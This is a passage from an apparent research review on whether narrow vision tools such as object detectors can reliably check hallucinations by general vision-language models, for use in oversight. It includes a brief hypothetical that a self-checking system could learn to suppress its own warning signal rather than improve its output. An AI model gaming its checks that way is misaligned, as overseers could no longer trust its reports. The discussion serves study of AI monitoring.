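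The rates probably wouldn't stay the same either. In *Seeing is Believing*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a checker called VBackChecker on 3,000 descriptions by 18 models, ranging from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a model with half a billion parameters. VBackChecker tries to outline what a description refers to. If it finds a match, it accepts the description and returns a mask. Otherwise it rejects the description and explains what is wrong. It combines a segmentation model with a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, so it isn't a purely narrow tool, but it is trained for this one job.

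About half of the descriptions contain an error, so guessing would be right about half the time. VBackChecker was right on 62.5%. GPT-4o was right on 63.9% when it gave only a verdict and on 68.3% when it also explained itself. Guo and colleagues argue that checkers built from outside tools inherit those tools' limits, and they present VBackChecker as a way around this. But it has limits of its own, which show up in the results for individual models:

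| Writer of the descriptions | False descriptions flagged | True descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fuyu-8B | 73% | 25% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 62% | 24% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 51% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60% | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 48% |

Guo and colleagues call the performance consistent across models. The overall accuracies do look fairly similar, but a flag is more informative when the gap between the two columns is larger, and for GPT-4o the gap is only about nine points. The three commercial models have smaller gaps than any of the other 15 except LLaVA-1.5-13B, an older model whose true descriptions VBackChecker flagged slightly more often than its false ones. That exception and the small samples, which average about 170 descriptions per model, are reasons for caution. Still, the pattern fits the results on text in which a checker missed far more of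 a strong model's errors than of a weak one's.

### Counting with a slightly worse counter

Counting is a good test of whether a weaker tool can help, because the detector and the general model can answer the same questions. In *GroundCount*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026) used yes-or-no counting questions, such as whether a picture contains two bowls. They ran the YOLOv13x detector on each picture and added its findings to the question as a text list. Each entry gives an object's name, its rough position on a three-by-three grid, and the detector's confidence.

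In one picture, a bowl partly hides another. Alone, the model Qwen3-VL-2B found the first bowl but went back and forth about whether there was a second, and never reached an answer. When given a list that placed one bowl at the lower left and another at the middle left, it re-examined the picture and answered correctly.

Adding the detector raised the accuracy of the best model, Ovis2.5-2B, from 74.7% to 81.3% over all the counting questions, a gain of 6.6 points. The detector alone was right on 72.8%, so always using its answer would have made Ovis slightly worse. R-4B, which also started just above the detector, gained 6.2 points. The combination can beat both the model and the detector only if the two make different mistakes and the model often picks the right answer when they disagree.

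The models are small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and the gap between them and the detector is narrow. The experiment can't show whether the gain would remain if the general model counted much better than the detector.

How much the detector helped also depended on its cut-off, because the models could correct for a few false detections but not for many. When Chen, Shao and colleagues lowered the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3, the lists filled up with false detections, and every model did worse than with the original list. Ovis lost 15.0 points and Molmo2-4B lost 16.9, which left both well below their accuracy with no tool.

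One model, InternVL3.5-1B, got worse even at the better cut-off, falling from 64.0% to 62.5%. The list may have disrupted the way it rechecks its own reasoning. Leaving the confidence numbers out of the list raised its score by 4.8 points, to above its unaided accuracy. Three other models also did slightly or moderately better without those numbers.

Chen, Shao and colleagues also tried a more elaborate method, which uses a trained network to merge the detector's internal features with the general model's. Its best version reached 78.0% with Ovis, less than the plain list. The list's higher score is convenient for oversight, because a person can check a list against the picture.

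Misleading text also doesn't affect a detector, whereas the unaided models' counting accuracy fell by 16 to 34 points when the question came with a false written description of the picture.

### Why a detector's confidence is not the probability that an object is there

The confidence numbers may have been unhelpful partly because detectors' scores aren't calibrated probabilities. With an open-vocabulary detector, background texture or a very large box can match a query well by accident.

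Ren and colleagues try to turn such scores into better evidence by asking about the same object in four ways: the bare name, "a photo of" it, "an image containing" it, and the name followed by "in the scene." Their method, SSAV, takes the highest-scoring box for each wording. The average of the four scores is the semantic support, $S_{\text{sem}}$. The method then looks at whether the boxes are in the same place, grouping boxes whose shared area is at least half of the area they cover together:

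$$S_{\text{spa}} = \rho \, u \, \bar{d}, \qquad S = \sqrt{S_{\text{sem}} \, S_{\text{spa}}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of the four wordings whose boxes fall in the largest group, $u$ is the average overlap within that group, and $\bar{d}$ measures how clearly each best box beats the runner-up for the same wording. The value of $\bar{d}$ is 0.5 when the two boxes are tied and approaches 1 when the best box is far ahead. Because $S$ is a geometric mean, a high score in one part can't fully make up for a low score in the other.

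The numbers in this example, which returns to the café picture, are invented. All four wordings give nearly the same box for the kettle, so $\rho = 1$, $u = 0.9$ and $\bar{d} = 0.9$. With an average score of 0.7, $S$ is about 0.75. There are several cups, however, and different wordings may give boxes around different cups. If only two of the four agree and the runner-up is always just as good, then $\rho = 0.5$, $u = 0.9$ and $\bar{d} = 0.5$. The same average score of 0.7 then gives an $S$ of only 0.40, even though the cups are as real as the kettle. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this weakness with repeated objects and with small or hidden ones.

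The experiments used older models. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, SSAV raised accuracy on the adversarial POPE questions from 79.9% to 83.1% but lowered it on the random ones from 90.3% to 88.5%. With mPLUG-Owl2, a weaker model, SSAV raised adversarial accuracy from 67.8% to 80.8%. As with Woodpecker, the detector helped most where the model was least accurate and lowered accuracy where the model was already good.

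Someone has to choose how much weight to give the detector. On one adversarial subset, a moderate weight corrected 240 of LLaVA's answers and made 109 correct answers wrong, a net gain of 131. At two and a half times that weight, the net gain fell to 86 because the system more often denied the presence of objects that were there. A single query with just the object's name gave 2.5 of SSAV's 4.2 points of improvement on that subset, so the more careful scoring helps, but less than having a detector at all.

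When SSAV deleted weakly supported objects from LLaVA's captions, the share of captions that mentioned at least one absent object fell from 49.4% to 32.8%. Removing the same number of objects at random also lowered the share, to 43.4%, so more than a third of the apparent gain comes from simply shortening the captions. Of the 1,569 object claims in the captions, 373 were clear hallucinations and 38 were ambiguous. SSAV removed 464 claims, so at least 53 of those must have been true.

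### Claims that the tools can't test

All these results concern claims that somebody has already judged suitable for a tool to check. Woodpecker's prompts, for example, exclude many other claims by instructing GPT-3.5 to list only concrete objects, ask nothing that needs complex reasoning, and skip questions that are only about scenes or places.

Chang and colleagues concentrate on reasoning. In one example, a model wrongly infers that the person in a picture is a farmer. A detector can confirm that there is a person, but that doesn't test whether the person is a farmer. They also reran Woodpecker, which applies object checks, on MMBench, a broad test of visual abilities. VisualGLM's accuracy on questions about social relations fell from 46.2% to 17.9%. InstructBLIP's accuracy on predicting what happens next fell from 46.7% to 25.0%, but its accuracy on social relations rose from 27.6% to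 38.4%. Over the whole test, Woodpecker changed the three models' accuracy by −3.3, −1.2 and +0.2 points.

Chang and colleagues' system, Dentist, first sorts questions into perception and reasoning. For perception, it breaks the answer into short questions about details. For reasoning, it asks the model to think step by step. InstructBLIP's accuracy on reasoning questions was 31.2% with no checking and 35.9% with sorting, but only 25.5% when the researchers forced those questions through the perception route. An unsuitable check can therefore be worse than none, although this test involved no detector, because the model itself answered the questions about details.

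The opposite mistake is to check a claim that the text never made. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, studied captions that name an object without asserting that it is there. A caption may mention "a bench for people to sit on" or "a painting of a ship," or say that no cars are visible or that something is possibly a remote control. If the bench is empty, a detector will correctly find no people, and a checker that treats "people" as a claim will flag an accurate caption.

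Hsu and colleagues labeled 25,497 object mentions in captions generated by five models. When a caption mentioned an object without claiming it was present, CHAIR counted the mention as a hallucination about half the time. THRONE, a newer measure that uses a language model to judge whether the caption implies the object is present, did no better overall, though it handled explicit denials well.

These mistakes hardly mattered for older models. Mentions that assert nothing made up about 2% of the hallucinations that CHAIR counted in captions by LLaVA-1.5, compared with 28% to 37% in captions by four newer models. The newer models use this kind of language more often (in 4% to 5% of their mentions, compared with 1.3% for LLaVA-1.5) and hallucinate much less (on 6% to 9% of the objects they assert, compared with 28%). These false alarms come from the step that extracts claims, so a better detector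 wouldn't remove them.

A language model can do most of the sorting from the text alone. GPT-4o's labels matched those of human annotators for 91% of a sample of 250 mentions. It had the most trouble with hedged mentions such as "possibly a bird", and whether those count as claims is partly a matter of convention. A cheaper text filter caught 62% to 69% of the mentions that aren't claims, but also discarded 2% to 4% of the real hallucinations in the newer models' captions.

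The systems above differ on this point. Woodpecker prompts GPT-3.5 to list only objects that the text mentions with certainty. SSAV finds object claims by matching words against a vocabulary, so it would presumably query the detector about the people on the empty bench. Scores based on word matching can also mislead developers because, as Hsu and colleagues point out, a model that learned to hedge or deny less often could score better while hallucinating just as much.

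### Letting the model check itself

Because external tools can test only certain claims, some researchers prefer to have the model check its own output. A model can check any claim it can generate, including claims about reasoning, without relying on a detector that might fail.

Dentist is partly a system of this kind. GPT-3.5 writes the short questions and merges the answers, but only the original model examines the image. Asking that model again in smaller questions worked better than checking with a detector, as Woodpecker does. On the random POPE questions, Dentist raised LLaVA's accuracy from 79.7% to 87.3%, while Woodpecker raised it to 84.8%. On the adversarial questions, Dentist raised InstructBLIP's accuracy from 78.8% to 80.8%, while Woodpecker lowered it to 77.6%.

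Veikherman and colleagues estimate that LLaVA-1.6 had encoded the necessary evidence in most of its errors. This suggests that the information is often there and that a second question can bring it out.

REVERSE, a system from Wu and colleagues, checks a model's text as the model generates it. They fine-tuned models on 1.3 million samples in which each important phrase ends with one of two markers, depending on whether the phrase fits the picture. They made the wrong phrases by altering correct answers with rules and a language model. As the trained model writes, the system tracks the probability of the "doesn't fit" marker. If this passes a threshold, the model goes back to the last phrase it was confident about and tries again, with more randomness and a hint about which words may be wrong. If several attempts fail, it goes back to the start of the sentence. If it still can't produce a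 phrase that passes, the system returns the text with a warning.

For LLaVA-1.5, REVERSE reduced the share of descriptions that mentioned an object not in the picture from 50.0% to 37.0%, while Woodpecker reduced it to 45.8%. On AMBER, a second captioning test, both had a hallucination rate of 30.4%, but REVERSE's descriptions mentioned slightly more of what was in the pictures.

A stricter threshold brought the first figure down to 13.6%. But the descriptions then mentioned only 26.9% of the objects in AMBER's pictures, down from 51.0%. The model became much more reliable largely by saying less, the same tradeoff SSAV makes when it deletes objects.

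Woodpecker is also a fairly weak method to compare against by now. SSAV reduced the corresponding figure for LLaVA-1.5-7B to 32.8%, from almost the same starting point. This weakens any claim that self-checking has made detectors obsolete, but it doesn't show that the detector is better, because Wu and colleagues and Ren and colleagues ran separate tests whose details may differ.

The more basic difference for oversight is that REVERSE uses one model, with one image encoder, both to write a phrase and to decide whether it fits, so trying again can't recover a detail that the encoder lost. The model also won't go back to revise a phrase when it is confidently wrong. A separate detector might catch these mistakes, though it may well make the same ones.

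A model that checks itself also controls the result of the check. If developers rewarded REVERSE for producing text that passes, it could learn to lower the probability of the warning marker instead of improving the text. Developers would need an external check to detect this. Wu and colleagues used one, CHAIR, which measures REVERSE's errors against objects that people had labeled in the pictures.

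## Intervention experiments: when the tool and the model disagree

When a general model reads a tool's output before answering, its final accuracy doesn't show what the output contributed. A gain of two points could come from many corrected answers and almost as many newly wrong ones. To separate these effects, researchers either record the model's answer just before and just after it receives the output, or replace the output with a false one and measure how the answer changes. Replacement is stronger evidence about causes, because in a before-and-after comparison the answer can also change because the model reasoned for another round.

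### Recording the answer before and after each tool call

Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, tested the open model Qwen3-VL-30B on five benchmarks with questions about counting, spatial relations and small details. The model alternated between writing out its reasoning and calling one of six tools: OCR, two versions of object detection, segmentation, cropping and depth estimation. Before and after each call, the researchers asked it for its current best answer as a single letter. These forced answers were only for analysis and did not affect the rest of the run.

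Of 15,782 tool calls, 11.8% turned a wrong answer into a right one, 9.9% turned a right answer into a wrong one, and 78.3% left the answer unchanged. That is about 1,860 corrections and 1,560 new errors, for a net gain of about 300 right answers. Some calls that didn't change the answer may still have helped, for instance by leading to a more useful call later.

To examine wrong tool outputs, Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 calls and used a vision-language model to label whether the picture could confirm or refute each output and whether the output was correct. By these labels, the picture could settle 802 of the outputs. In 309 of those cases, the tool was wrong and the model under test had the right answer before the call. That model then switched to a wrong answer in 43 of the 309 (13.9%). The researchers treat this rate as a rough estimate because two runs of the annotation disagreed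 on at least one label for 35% of the calls.

The figure should also be compared with a baseline, because a model can abandon a right answer after a correct output too, perhaps by misreading it. The 9.9% is a share of all calls, including those where the model was already wrong, so the rate must be higher among calls where it was right beforehand. If the model was right before 70% of its calls, roughly its final accuracy, it switched to a wrong answer in 14% of those cases overall, about as often as after wrong outputs. The 43 cases are therefore weak evidence that the tools' errors caused the switches.

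### A false report that nothing is there

A second experiment by Liu and colleagues tests the cause directly. They used photographs in which people had labeled the objects and picked objects that were definitely present. Instead of running a detector, they made up its result, telling the model either that the detector had found the object with high confidence or that it had found no such object. They then asked the model whether the object was visible and measured the probability it gave to "yes."

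| Instruction to the model | True message | False message |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.993 | 0.142 |
| Distrust tool outputs that contradict the picture | 0.991 | 0.461 |

Only the message differs between the columns, so the false message caused the drop. Telling the model to be skeptical recovered a little over a third of the loss and did almost no harm when the message was true. On average, though, the model still leaned toward answering that a plainly visible object was absent.

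This effect looks much larger than the 43 switches in 309 cases, although the two experiments measure different things. A real detector returns boxes drawn on the picture, which the model can inspect, but the made-up "nothing found" message gives it nothing to look at. That message also answers the researchers' exact question, while a misplaced box may hardly matter to the question.

False reports of absence are an ordinary kind of detector error, since a half-hidden object can easily score below the cut-off.

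### Deciding whether to run the tool

Since the model had trouble discounting a bad output once it had read it, Liu and colleagues built a gate that acts earlier. ToolGate is a small program outside the model that intercepts each proposed call and either runs it or returns a fixed message that it skipped the call. Ideally, it would run a call only when the following value is high enough to justify the cost:

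$$\text{value of a call} = P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{run}) - P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{skip})$$

Nobody can observe both outcomes in the same run, so the researchers trained the gate on a substitute. They counted a call as worth running only if it turned the forced answer from wrong to right and the final answer was also right. The gate converts the text of the run so far and the proposed call into a list of numbers, adds a few facts such as which tool it is and whether the model has already used it, and applies logistic regression. It runs the call if the predicted probability is at least 0.5. Its input does not include the picture or the tool's output.

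Cost in the table below is the amount of text the model processes, relative to the same model without the gate.

| Model and gate | Accuracy | Calls per question | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B, no gate | 70.8% | 2.73 | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, gate from other datasets | 71.2% | 1.00 | 64% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, gate from the test benchmarks | 72.5% | 1.02 | 67% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, no gate | 75.2% | 1.34 | 100% |
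| Qwen3-VL-235B, gate from other datasets | 75.3% | 0.20 | 69% |

The savings are convincing, but the accuracy gain is less so. The best-performing gate learned from runs on the same benchmarks used to test it, apparently including nearly all the test questions in four of the five. A similar gate for the larger model lowered accuracy by 1.3 points.

Skipping 85% of the larger model's calls barely changed its accuracy. With a stricter gate that left one call for every 20 questions, accuracy was still 74.4%. The six tools together therefore seem to have added about a percentage point or less for this model on these benchmarks.

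The gate isn't especially good at recognizing useful calls. Given one useful and one useless call by the smaller model, it ranks the useful one higher about two times in three. A version given only the name of the requested tool reached 72.1% accuracy, so much of the waste came from particular tools. Instructions to the model worked worse. When told to use tools sparingly, the smaller model still made 2.40 calls per question and its accuracy fell to 69.8%. When asked to judge whether each call was worthwhile, it made 5.88 calls per question and its accuracy fell to 60.0%.

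A model can instead be trained to make this decision itself. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools Always Beneficial?*, trained a model to declare at the start of each answer whether it will use a zoom tool. The training rewards correct answers in both modes and penalizes wrong answers that follow a tool call. It also adjusts the rewards so that neither mode dominates before the model has learned both. In one of their examples of how zooming can hurt, an earlier model was asked where a person stood relative to a car and enlarged only the car, so it could no longer see their relative positions.

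### Replacing the pictures that a tool returns

In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested six open models that can crop and enlarge part of a picture before answering. Unlike a detector's output, a crop contains no verdict, and the model processes it with its own image encoder. The experiments therefore show whether models use the crops they make, which is only part of what matters when another system supplies a judgment.

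The experiment replaced every crop that a model requested with a crop of the same shape from a random place in the same picture. The results below come from 191 questions about small details. The last column shows the results when models that had used up their 12 tool calls were made to answer anyway.

| Model | No tool | Real crops | Random crops | Random crops, answer required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
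| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | – |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | – |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | – |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 73.0% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 36.6% |

DeepEyes made about one tool call per question, and its accuracy barely depended on what the calls returned. In one example, the researchers replaced the crop of a glove with random colored dots. DeepEyes wrote that the glove was "indeed" made of something like rubber, describing a smooth texture that the dots could not have shown. Thyme's result is weak evidence, because Thyme made only about one call for every ten questions.

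The two Qwen models and Mini-o3, by contrast, often detected that a crop didn't show what they had requested, and tried again. Qwen3-VL-8B went from 1.1 calls per question to 6.5, and Mini-o3 from 2.1 to 9.1. Many runs reached the limit without an answer, which explains much of the Qwen models' drop in accuracy. But even when forced to answer, all three models were less accurate than with no tool. Real crops raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by seven points, while random crops lowered it by 11. The models still had the original picture, but they didn't reliably fall back on it after detecting a bad crop.

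Wang and colleagues also tried noise and plain black images. Qwen3-VL-8B did best with black images, at 61.8%, and in one example it treated the black image as a technical fault and answered from the original picture. The researchers conclude that plausible false crops fool the Qwen models more than obviously broken ones. But plausibility can't be the whole explanation, because noise is no more plausible than a black image and it lowered the same model to 28.8%.

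### How often the answer depends on the crop

A false crop early in a run can change everything the model does afterwards. To isolate the effect of one crop, Wang and colleagues kept the preceding text and the tool request fixed and changed only the returned picture. They then read off the probabilities of the possible answers. Let $g$ be the probability of the right answer minus that of the strongest wrong one. Their measure, visual evidence gain, comes down to

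$$\text{visual evidence gain} = g_{\text{real crop}} - g_{\text{random crop}}$$

Calling a tool can raise a model's confidence regardless of what the tool returns. DeepEyes's $g$ rose by 0.41 on average after a real crop and by 0.36 after a random one. Measuring $g$ only before and after the real crop would have made the whole 0.41 look like the tool's effect.

The researchers report this measure for three models:

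| Model | Calls where the crop changed $g$ by less than 0.01 | Calls where it changed $g$ by more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56% | 29% |
| Mini-o3 | 29% | 34% |

A crop may have no effect because the model was already almost certain of the right answer, rather than because it ignored the crop. Before 64% of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls, $g$ was already above 0.95. In its other calls, the average gain was 0.55, a very large effect. This model uses crops well when it needs them, but it also requests many it doesn't need.

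Wang and colleagues then classified whole runs by whether the model used its crops effectively. DeepEyes did so in 7.9% of runs, Qwen3-VL-8B in 20.9%, Qwen3-VL-4B in 24.1% and Mini-o3 in 45.0%. The effective runs account for all of Qwen3-VL-8B's overall gain from cropping. Most of Qwen3-VL-8B's other runs are labeled "calling without looking," which is somewhat unfair because the category includes runs where the model was already confident and right.

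Most single crops hardly affect Qwen3-VL-8B's answer, yet random crops greatly reduce its accuracy in normal runs. The two results are compatible because the first is measured immediately after one crop. In a normal run, the model can respond to a bad crop by requesting another, and the damage builds up over many calls.

### Inherited errors and unused evidence

Failure analyses of ordinary runs show the same two problems with real perception tools. In *Reinforced Visual Perception with Tools*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter models to use an object detector, a depth estimator, an edge detector and a zoom tool. In one failure of their system, ReVPT, the detector labeled a mattress as a pillow, and the model wrongly answered a question it could have solved without the tool. In another, the depth estimator returned a usable map, but the model did not use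 it in its reasoning and answered wrongly. UNIHD's two published failures also include one of each kind.

The ReVPT paper argues that perception tools help less as models grow, because larger image encoders reduce the need for them and some tool outputs contradict answers the model already had right. It predicts that the most advanced models will benefit again by writing their own tools in code.

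In *VTC-Bench*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 680 problems and 32 basic image operations, such as rotating a picture or isolating a color. They describe over-reliance on tool results as one of two main failure modes, but don't report how often it occurs. In their example, a model adopts an intermediate result as its answer without checking it against the picture, and misses the correct target. Unlike detectors, these operations use whatever settings the model chooses, so a model that accepts a bad result may be trusting its own earlier mistake.

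*OpenVLHarness* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the best source on how often each kind of failure occurs. It analyzes 9,893 failed runs by Qwen3-VL-8B equipped with perception, search and coding tools. Another model, Kimi K3, labeled the main cause of each failure, and its labels agreed with human ones on 92% of a sample of 100. In tasks that involve counting and locating objects, incorrect tool output was the main cause of 75% of failures, especially in crowded pictures where the tools missed objects or merged several into one. Correct output that the model ignored or couldn't use accounted for only 3% to 8% of failures across the four kinds of task.

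In this system, inherited errors were far more common than neglected evidence, at least in tasks that depend on finding objects. However, the sample contains only failures, so it leaves out every run in which the model rejected a wrong tool output and answered correctly. Relying on the tools can also be worthwhile despite inherited errors. On the five counting and locating benchmarks, the same model's average score rose from about 18 to 38 with the tools, because it performed so poorly without them.

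### Training a model to doubt its tools

Deference isn't fixed, and training might teach a model when to reject a tool's output. The most relevant case is *MEDVISTAGYM* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to use 15 tools, including detectors and segmentation models, to answer questions about medical images. Merely adding the tools lowered average accuracy on six benchmarks, from 54.7% to 38.9% for InternVL3-8B and from 67.2% to 64.1% for GPT-5.

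The researchers then trained InternVL3-8B in two stages. The first was meant to teach it to reassess tool outputs and revise its decisions by imitating successful runs from GPT-5. In the second, it practiced with live tools and received rewards for its results. Its accuracy with tools rose to 63.1%.

Lu and colleagues report that the model acquired robustness to imperfect tool outputs, and illustrate this with a case of multi-turn reasoning. The case is evidence that a trained model can override a bad tool, but it doesn't show how often the model does so, or how often it wrongly overrides a good one. The rise in accuracy has other causes too. The share of tool calls that were correct in both format and choice of tool rose from 24% before training to 99% afterwards. The researchers warn that noisy tool outputs can still lead the model to wrong conclusions.

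The reward includes a bonus for calling at least one tool and answering correctly, even if the tool's output played no part in the answer. Wang and colleagues suspect that rewards based only on outcomes are why many models request crops that have no effect on their answers. Testing this would require training otherwise identical models with different rewards, which they leave to future work.

### Who has the last word

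A model that defers to a tool repeats the tool's errors. If the model can overrule the tool, it can do so even when the tool is right, and then the tool no longer works as a check. Better training can improve the model's decisions about when to overrule the tool, but the model being checked still makes those decisions.

In the earlier example, the tool disagrees with 45 of the model's 50 false claims and with 95 true ones. Suppose the model abandons 13.9% of those true claims, a rough figure borrowed from Liu and colleagues. That adds about 13 errors, so the model must correct at least 13 of the 45 false claims to break even. If it corrects 36, its errors fall from 50 to 27. But it keeps nine false claims that the tool was right to dispute, and nobody will know unless someone has kept the tool's output.

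These experiments all test models that use tools. When an outside judge uses the tool instead, the model never reads the tool's output, so it can't copy the tool's mistakes or dismiss results that contradict its own answer. The drop from 0.993 to 0.142 therefore doesn't measure how often an outside check based on a detector would fail.

The results do apply when the judge is a general model that reads tool outputs, as in UNIHD. Such a judge might reject a true claim because a detector missed the object, or accept a false one despite a correct detection. Researchers could measure both by giving the judge false tool reports about another model's claims and counting the verdicts that change.

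If a model reads the detector's report before answering, its agreement with the detector is poor evidence, because it may have just adopted the report. An overseer can avoid this by recording the model's answer first and running the tool separately. The model can still use the tool's output to revise its answer, and any original disagreement stays on record for someone else to review. A gate like ToolGate would interfere with this, because it learns to skip calls that leave the answer unchanged, and an overseer needs those calls to learn where the tool and the model independently agree.

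## Benchmark comparisons: where narrow tools still see better than general models

When a tool and a general model disagree, a person needs to know which is more accurate at that task to decide which to believe. By late 2026, the best general models had passed older detectors at finding rare objects and older text readers at reading street signs. But tools trained for one kind of picture still did better on that kind, sometimes by a very wide margin. The ranking can also depend on how a test scores the answers.

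### How a test scores a box, a point or an outline

Most detection tests compare a predicted box with one that a person drew. The overlap is the area that the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. A loose test accepts an overlap of 0.5, and a strict one may require 0.95. Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *GroundAnything*, work out what this means for a box of the right size that sits a distance $d$ too far to one side. If the object has width $w$, then

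$$\text{overlap} = \frac{w-d}{w+d}$$

The box around a cup 39 pixels wide can be off by up to 13 pixels under the loose test, but by only one pixel under the strict test. Mask overlap is the same ratio, computed from the pixels inside outlines instead of boxes.

F1 combines precision, the share of predicted boxes that match a labeled object, and recall, the share of labeled objects that get a matching box. Some tests average F1 over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Point F1 uses points instead of boxes and counts a point as correct if it falls anywhere on the object.

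Mean average precision (mAP) also uses the detector's confidence. For each category, the tester sorts the boxes from most to least confident, tracks precision as recall rises down the list, and averages it. The mAP is the mean of these averages over all categories. General models don't give confidence scores unless asked, so mAP can understate how well they see.

The loose measures are closer to what a caption checker needs. A tool checking that there are three cups has to find each cup, but its boxes can be slightly too wide. Strict overlap matters for measurements, such as the width of a crack or a blood vessel.

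### Everyday objects, rare objects and crowds

Yu and colleagues tested dozens of models on the same detection benchmarks. The table compares Grounding DINO with a small general model, Qwen3.5-9B, and a frontier one, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. All scores are F1 out of 100.

| Images | Measure | Grounding DINO | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (COCO) | Boxes, loose overlap | 81.4 | 70.6 | 79.8 |
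| Everyday objects (COCO) | Points | 70.4 | 72.2 | 82.2 |
| Many rare categories (LVIS) | Boxes, loose overlap | 64.3 | 66.0 | 72.6 |
| Many rare categories (LVIS) | Boxes, averaged overlaps | 52.6 | 48.9 | 55.0 |
| Many rare categories (LVIS) | Points | 55.1 | 64.0 | 77.1 |
| Crowded scenes (Dense200) | Boxes, loose overlap | 27.7 | 40.5 | 86.8 |
| Small objects seen from drones (VisDrone) | Boxes, loose overlap | 47.2 | 50.5 | 65.2 |

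Woodpecker and UNIHD both rely on Grounding DINO to find objects. Grounding DINO still draws boxes about as well as a frontier model on everyday photographs. But its point F1 on rare objects is well below that of a general model with only 9 billion parameters, and in crowded scenes it is far behind both models. Attaching either checking system to a current model without replacing the detector therefore often means checking the model with a detector that is worse at finding objects.

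The point scores probably exaggerate the gap, though. On LVIS boxes, Grounding DINO is close to Qwen3.5-9B at loose overlap and ahead of it on the average. A detector produces boxes, so each box has to be converted to a point. If that point is the center, it can land in the hole of a ring or between the legs of a chair. This might explain why Grounding DINO scores 11 points lower on COCO with points than with boxes, while Astra scores slightly higher. Astra still leads on LVIS by all three measures in the table. Grounding DINO is ahead there only at the strict overlap of 0.95, by 24.8 to 24.0.

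Precision and recall are more informative than F1 for judging a checker. At loose overlap on LVIS, Grounding DINO has a precision of 82.6% and a recall of 52.6%, compared with 73.9% and 71.4% for Astra. The differences are larger on the drone pictures, where Grounding DINO has a precision of 87.1% and a recall of 32.4%, compared with 65.8% and 64.6% for Astra. So when Grounding DINO finds an object, the object is usually there, but when it finds nothing, this is only weak evidence that the object is absent. An overseer could accept the claims it confirms and treat the rest as unresolved rather than false. The false-alarm rate on captions should be lower than these recall figures suggest, because captions tend to mention prominent objects, and the detector can confirm that there is a car by finding just one of many.

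Phrases that pick out one object among several are harder for the detector, and the general models handle them consistently and much better. On RefCOCOg, which tests such phrases, Grounding DINO scores 58.4 at a loose overlap threshold, while Qwen3.5-9B scores 89.9 and Astra 92.1. Telling the cups on the counter from the cup on the poster is a problem of this kind.

### Newer specialists built from general models

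Grounding DINO dates from 2023, and newer tools do much better. The same group built a 4-billion-parameter model that only locates objects, text, on-screen buttons and parts of a page. Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) report in *Grounding PI* that it averages 73.7 over 34 benchmarks, compared with 71.5 for Astra. In crowded scenes, its bounding boxes score 74.5, averaged over overlap thresholds, compared with 65.0 for Astra and 24.9 for Grounding DINO. Astra is far better at finding the right button in complex software (93.2% to 65.8%) and at pointing to places described by their spatial relations (85.9% to 75.5%).

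The specialist's developers ran these comparisons and chose the prompts for Astra, which may favor their own model. But the result is plausible, and it means a small tool trained for the job can still match a frontier model.

Such a tool may be a less independent check than Grounding DINO. It starts from the image encoder of Kimi K3, a general model, and the language model Qwen3-4B, and its training data includes labels from several other models. An overseer who used it to check Kimi K3 would be relying on Kimi K3's own encoder, although further training has probably changed it somewhat. Greater accuracy could therefore come with more shared errors, and average scores don't show whether the tool is a better check overall.

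### Unfamiliar images

General models learn mostly from internet pictures, so specialist models might keep an advantage on kinds of pictures that are rare online. *DetPO* (Gare, Peri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on RF20-VL, a collection of 20 datasets that includes X-rays, aerial photographs and pictures of industrial defects.

Given only the category names, the best specialist, LLMDet, reached an mAP of 17.2. Grounding DINO reached 16.8 and SAM 3 16.3. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, also given only the names, reached 21.9.

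The researchers then improved the prompts automatically. A general model writes a description of each category from ten labeled examples and uses it to search the training pictures. It then rewrites the description to exclude the worst false detection and include the worst miss. After several rounds, the version that does best on separate pictures becomes the final prompt. A second general model, Qwen3-VL, then estimates the probability that each box Gemini drew contains an example of the category. Together these steps raised Gemini's score to 26.4.

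That puts Gemini about nine points ahead of LLMDet, but the specialists in this comparison did not use the labeled examples. When the researchers fine-tuned Grounding DINO on the same few examples, it scored 33.4, which put a specialist back ahead of Gemini.

| Images | Best specialist, names only | Gemini 3 Pro, optimized prompts | Grounding DINO, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial | 32.3 | 26.2 | 39.9 |
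| Documents | 15.3 | 35.7 | 34.5 |
| Plants and animals | 33.7 | 35.4 | 45.7 |
| Industrial | 13.8 | 23.3 | 37.8 |
| Medical | 2.0 | 3.9 | 23.3 |
| Sports | 14.2 | 28.2 | 26.3 |

On medical images, every model without fine-tuning nearly fails, and better prompts hardly help. In sports, the categories are often actions, such as a volleyball serve, that depend on where the player stands and what else is happening. There, the general model still outperforms even the fine-tuned detector.

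Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, and Gare and colleagues expect the next generation of general models to overtake fine-tuned detectors. That may already have happened in some of these domains. But for an overseer who checks one kind of picture, the useful finding is that ten labeled examples per category roughly doubled the detector's score.

The general models' errors in this test can also be very one-sided. Before the prompts were improved, Qwen3-VL-30B labeled 98% of the sound fishplates (metal bars that join two rails) in one dataset as defective. Even the full method recognized only about 12% of them as sound. A checker with mediocre average accuracy could catch most of these errors if it didn't share the bias.

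### Driving in rain, snow and glare

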